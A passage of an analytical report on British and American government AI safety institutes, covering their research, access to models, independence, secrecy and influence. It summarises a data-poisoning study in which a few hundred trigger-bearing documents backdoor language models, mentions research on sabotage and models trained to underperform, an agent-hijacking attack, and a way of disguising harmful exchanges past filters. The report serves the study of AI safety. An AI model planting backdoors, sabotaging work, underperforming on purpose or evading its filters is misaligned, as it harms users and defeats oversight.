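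Both counts end before most of the institutes' major studies appeared, and the companies' research has since changed. Anthropic's own analysis of the Mythos 5 attacks, for example, shows that companies no longer leave the study of model misbehaviour to others.

### How closely the British institute has followed its rule

UK AISI's tests of unreleased models on cyber ranges it built with the NCSC's advice are the clearest examples of work that others cannot do. A company could build a hard range for its own models, and Irregular tests models from several companies, but neither has the same access to government knowledge of real attacks.

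The persuasion experiments are an example of work that few others were doing. Universities could have run them, and several took part, but a search by Strauss and colleagues found few papers on the subject. The institute also surveyed people's emotional reliance on chatbots, and the same search found no papers on that.

UK AISI's research on control and hidden sabotage also addresses gaps that Delaney and colleagues identified. Its auditing game used models that researchers had trained to deliberately underperform. These models are similar to the model organisms that companies have little incentive to build.

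Other projects fit the rule less clearly. Debate falls under the study of human feedback, the largest category of company research, and Geoffrey Irving proposed the method while at OpenAI. University researchers developed some of the same statistical methods as the institute, at least one of them before the institute did. A well-equipped university group could probably have trained the fairly small models in the institute's study of filtered protein data.

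UK AISI also studies much the same broad subjects as the companies, whose research Strauss and colleagues found was most concentrated in pre-release testing and alignment. Its work differs more in who does it and under what conditions. A company has a commercial interest in reporting that its own model is safe, and the institute's founding paper called for government evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". That is a good reason to repeat a company's test, even though companies already study the subject.

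The institute has published little on some neglected subjects, including medicine, finance and copyright. Its 2025 agenda prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and risks that the most advanced models make worse. The agenda applies a version of the founding rule only to solutions, favouring those that a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver. Ordinary harms from widely used products could therefore receive little public research, because the institute looks for severe risks and the companies have the data but little incentive to publish it.

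### Useful science and science for regulators

The American political scientist Donald Stokes's idea of "use-inspired basic research" helps to describe what the institutes do. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), Stokes objected to placing all research on a single line from pure to applied. He asked whether a project seeks a general understanding of how something works and, separately, whether it is meant to have a practical use. The physicist Niels Bohr studied the atom without a use in mind, while Thomas Edison developed electric lighting with little interest in the underlying science. Stokes's example of use-inspired basic research is Louis Pasteur's work on fermentation, which helped producers whose alcohol kept spoiling and also helped to found microbiology.

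Some of UK AISI's work has a practical aim and is also of general scientific interest. Its researchers study debate because they want a safe way to train future systems, but a theorem about when honest arguments win would be of interest even if nobody trained a system that way. The same is true of the research on whether a model can relearn knowledge that developers filtered out.

Stokes's category does not fit the model tests, which take up much of the institutes' effort. A test of whether GPT-5.5 can complete The Last Ones has an obvious use, but it adds little to a general understanding of AI, and the result may be out of date within months.

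In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and government, distinguished research science from regulatory science, which helps officials decide, for example, whether to restrict a pesticide. The work of AI safety institutes is more like regulatory science. Regulatory scientists work to deadlines and under political pressure, often with incomplete evidence. Much of their data stays unpublished, and they answer to legislators, courts and companies as well as to other scientists.

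Pre-deployment tests have many of these features. The release date sets the deadline, some results go only to officials and the developer, and ministers are the main readers. But in Jasanoff's examples a regulator makes a decision at the end. A pesticide maker in the United States must submit safety data before it can sell a product, and opponents can challenge the regulator's decision in court. An AI developer can refuse an institute's test or ignore the result, and a critic has no formal way to challenge the institute's conclusions.

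### A shared study of data poisoning

Researchers also collaborate across the three settings. In October 2025, staff from UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a joint study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training text. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger phrase. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

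Earlier studies assumed that to poison a model, an attacker would need to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would take more documents to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

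The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice the amount of ordinary text. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

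The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of them. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so an attacker who needed 0.1% of the data would have had to plant about 155,000 documents.

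Souly and colleagues then tested other backdoors. They continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. They found the same pattern when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present, a backdoor closer to what a criminal would want.

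The study undermines the assumption that larger models are safer because their larger training sets dilute poisoned documents. It does not show that 250 documents could compromise a frontier model. The largest model tested was much smaller than a frontier model, and an attacker would also have to get the documents into a developer's training data. The German backdoor also slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

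Six of the 13 authors came from the Alan Turing Institute, four from UK AISI and three from Anthropic. Each organisation had at least one core contributor and one senior adviser, and both contact addresses belonged to UK AISI staff. The line between institutions is also blurred, because two of the UK AISI authors also had posts at Oxford and one of the Anthropic authors was also at ETH Zurich. This much mixing is unusual, given that Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little joint authorship between the companies and universities they studied.

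The study required enough computing power to train dozens of models, which few universities have. It also required a company willing to publicise a weakness, and doing so was probably easier because the weakness could affect every developer. It did not require secret knowledge or an unreleased commercial model.

### How the institutes get access to models

Before the British institute opened, leading companies had promised its predecessor, the taskforce, priority access to their models. The founding paper said the government would seek the same access for the institute, and that it expected companies to respond to the institute's findings and act where governments identified risks. Neither the companies' promises nor the government's expectations were legally binding.

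In May 2026 the American institute, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently give it versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret information, and experts from other agencies can take part. CAISI can continue testing a model after its release (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

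Microsoft announced a similar agreement with UK AISI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, said rigorous testing was essential to "building trust and confidence" in advanced AI. Companies have a commercial reason to take part, because customers may trust a product more if a government has tested it. The companies also get free advice from specialists.

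The possibility of regulation also gives companies a reason to grant access. Araujo and colleagues argue that government institutes can negotiate access more easily than private evaluators, because companies that refuse risk stronger enforcement later. This pressure depends on whether companies believe the threat, so it is weaker in a country whose government has promised not to regulate AI heavily.

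A developer that declines testing before release faces no penalty. The institute can wait until the model is public and test it like any other customer, but the safeguards will be on, so the results will be a weaker measure of the model's full ability. If the developer publishes the weights, the institute no longer needs its consent, which is how CAISI can test Chinese models without an agreement.

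Refusals may also go unnoticed, since neither institute has a legal duty to reveal which models it asked to see. In April 2024 *Politico* reported that companies were failing to give UK AISI the access they had promised. Araujo and colleagues note that the institute denied this. Without a public record of requests and replies, outsiders could not tell which account was right.

### Independence from the companies

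Critics worry that an institute that needs a company's permission to test its models will avoid upsetting it. Araujo and colleagues describe a related concern, that cooperation based on voluntary promises could weaken oversight and reduce governments' appetite for regulation. They suggest that the institutes be transparent, concentrate on technical work and leave regulation to other agencies. That would avoid giving regulatory powers to people who depend on the companies' cooperation, but the institutes would still need permission to test the companies' next models.

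The institutes' publications provide some evidence of their independence. Anthropic is very unlikely to have welcomed UK AISI's findings about sabotage by Mythos Preview and the attacks by Mythos 5, yet it continued to work with the institute. This evidence is limited because outsiders can't see any findings that the institute softened or left out.

Staff also move between the institutes and the companies. The founding paper included plans for secondments, in which company staff would work temporarily at the institute. Someone who expects to return to a company may hesitate to criticise it. People who trained at the same few companies may also share assumptions about which risks matter.

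The institutes see hiring from companies as a strength, because few people outside the companies know how to test the most advanced models. It would be difficult to build a competent laboratory without these hires. The institutes could reduce the risk of conflicts of interest without excluding them by publishing rules, such as a ban on evaluating a recent employer's models.

### What stays secret

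UK AISI says in its 2025 agenda that it cannot publish all of its methods and research aims because the work is sensitive. It gives no details of its biology and chemistry research. Publishing a list of the tasks a model can help with could guide someone who wanted to make a weapon.

This reason seldom applies to success rates, sample sizes and control group results, because they rarely help an attacker. They also let other researchers judge how strong a claim is.

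The American centre, CAISI, had completed 40 or more evaluations by May 2026, but it has published reports on far fewer models. Some of the unpublished evaluations are of unreleased models, and a company might share a model only if the results stay private. Still, the public cannot tell whether the published reports are typical. Several of the most detailed ones are about Chinese models, which CAISI can evaluate without an agreement with the developer.

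Universities would not accept this degree of secrecy, but companies are used to it. Delaney and colleagues note that a company may have good reasons not to publish, since some safety research also makes products more capable or helps attackers get round protections. Under government secrecy, the results can still reach people outside the company, including ministers and security agencies, but voters and independent scientists can't check what those people have been told.

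### Political direction

A government institute may be less open to commercial pressure but more open to political pressure. Araujo and colleagues argued in 2024 that being part of government helped keep the institutes focused on the public interest. Since then, governments in both countries have changed what they want from the research.

CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the White House's AI Action Plan. It lists a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the agreements' purposes. Governments can legitimately study that competition, but this purpose adds to the centre's conflict of interest when it compares American and Chinese models. Chris Fall, then the director, defended the agreements in scientific terms, calling "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding AI's effects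 on national security.

By November 2026, staff at the renamed centre were reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Regular contact could help the centre's findings reach people who can act on them. But an informal arrangement leaves no clear record of who asked for a test or a change to a report.

The British changes were milder. UK AISI says it has adapted its programme to new capabilities and risks, and to government and international priorities. As it shifted towards security, it gave less attention to research on bias, which universities continue to study. There is no public evidence that ministers have altered a result, but the choice of research questions can affect what the public learns even if all the published results are accurate.

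Universities offer some protection against shifts in political priorities, because one change of minister doesn't redirect a whole field. Their researchers depend on funders too, but if one funder rejects their work, they can apply to another. Staff at a government laboratory usually have to accept new priorities or leave.

### When findings changed something

UK AISI hopes to influence policy by informing officials, turn its findings into standards, and help developers improve their models. The effect on developers is the easiest to document because a company can say what it fixed.

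In September 2025, OpenAI described two previously unknown security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them with agent hijacking could, in some circumstances, take control of the computer session the agent was using and impersonate the user on other sites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

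OpenAI also said that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports about weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Some of the reports led to engineering fixes, changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, or further training for its filters. Anthropic said the same month that government testers had found a way to disguise harmful exchanges so that its filters missed them, and that it had redesigned part of its safeguards instead of only blocking that method.

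Both companies benefit from appearing cooperative, so their accounts may emphasise the successes. But the OpenAI case includes a specific fault and its repair, which makes it stronger evidence than a general statement that testing improved safety. It also shows the value of combining skills, since the attack used both ordinary software flaws and a weakness specific to AI agents.

In other cases, little seems to have changed. Repairs have not made safeguards reliable in general, and in 2026 UK AISI's specialists were still finding major gaps in every leading model they tested. A new model or product can introduce gaps even as a company fixes existing ones.

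Publishing a model's weakness does not ensure that the next model will be safer. CAISI reported how readily GLM-5.2 helped with attacks, but its successor, GLM-5.3, was no more reluctant when Irregular tested it a short time later. This is weak evidence that Z.ai ignored the finding, because the tests differed and the company had little time to respond.

Public reports can also arrive too late to affect a release. The institutes published their first two joint pre-deployment evaluations, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, some weeks after the models became available. The developers could have used the findings before the public saw them. After the July 2026 incident, UK AISI admitted that it had not always acted on its own findings in time.

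The effect on government policy is harder to trace, partly because UK AISI shares its findings with ministers and security agencies mostly in private. If a minister cancelled a risky project after a private briefing, the public would see no evidence of it. The amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, announced in October 2026, would cover serious AI incidents of the kind the institute had reported that summer. But AI companies had reported similar incidents, so the amendments can't be credited to the institute alone.

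### Outside evaluators in new commitments

After AI agents broke into companies' systems in the summer of 2026, the US government again relied on voluntary testing. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in early August that the White House had completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. A common framework could make the tests more consistent than separate agreements with each company would.

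Outsiders could examine little of the White House framework for testing AI models. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that many details of the process were confidential, even though the process could influence how companies develop AI. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

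An outside evaluator's role depends on whether the evaluator or the company chooses the tests, how long before release the evaluator gets the model, and whether it may publish a result the company dislikes. Unless its text settles these details, a promise of outside testing could mean months of work with the safeguards off or a few days with the public version.

The same questions apply to METR's planned review of UK AISI's July incident. METR relies on the institute's testing software. An evaluator with no such connection would be more independent, but might need longer to understand what went wrong.
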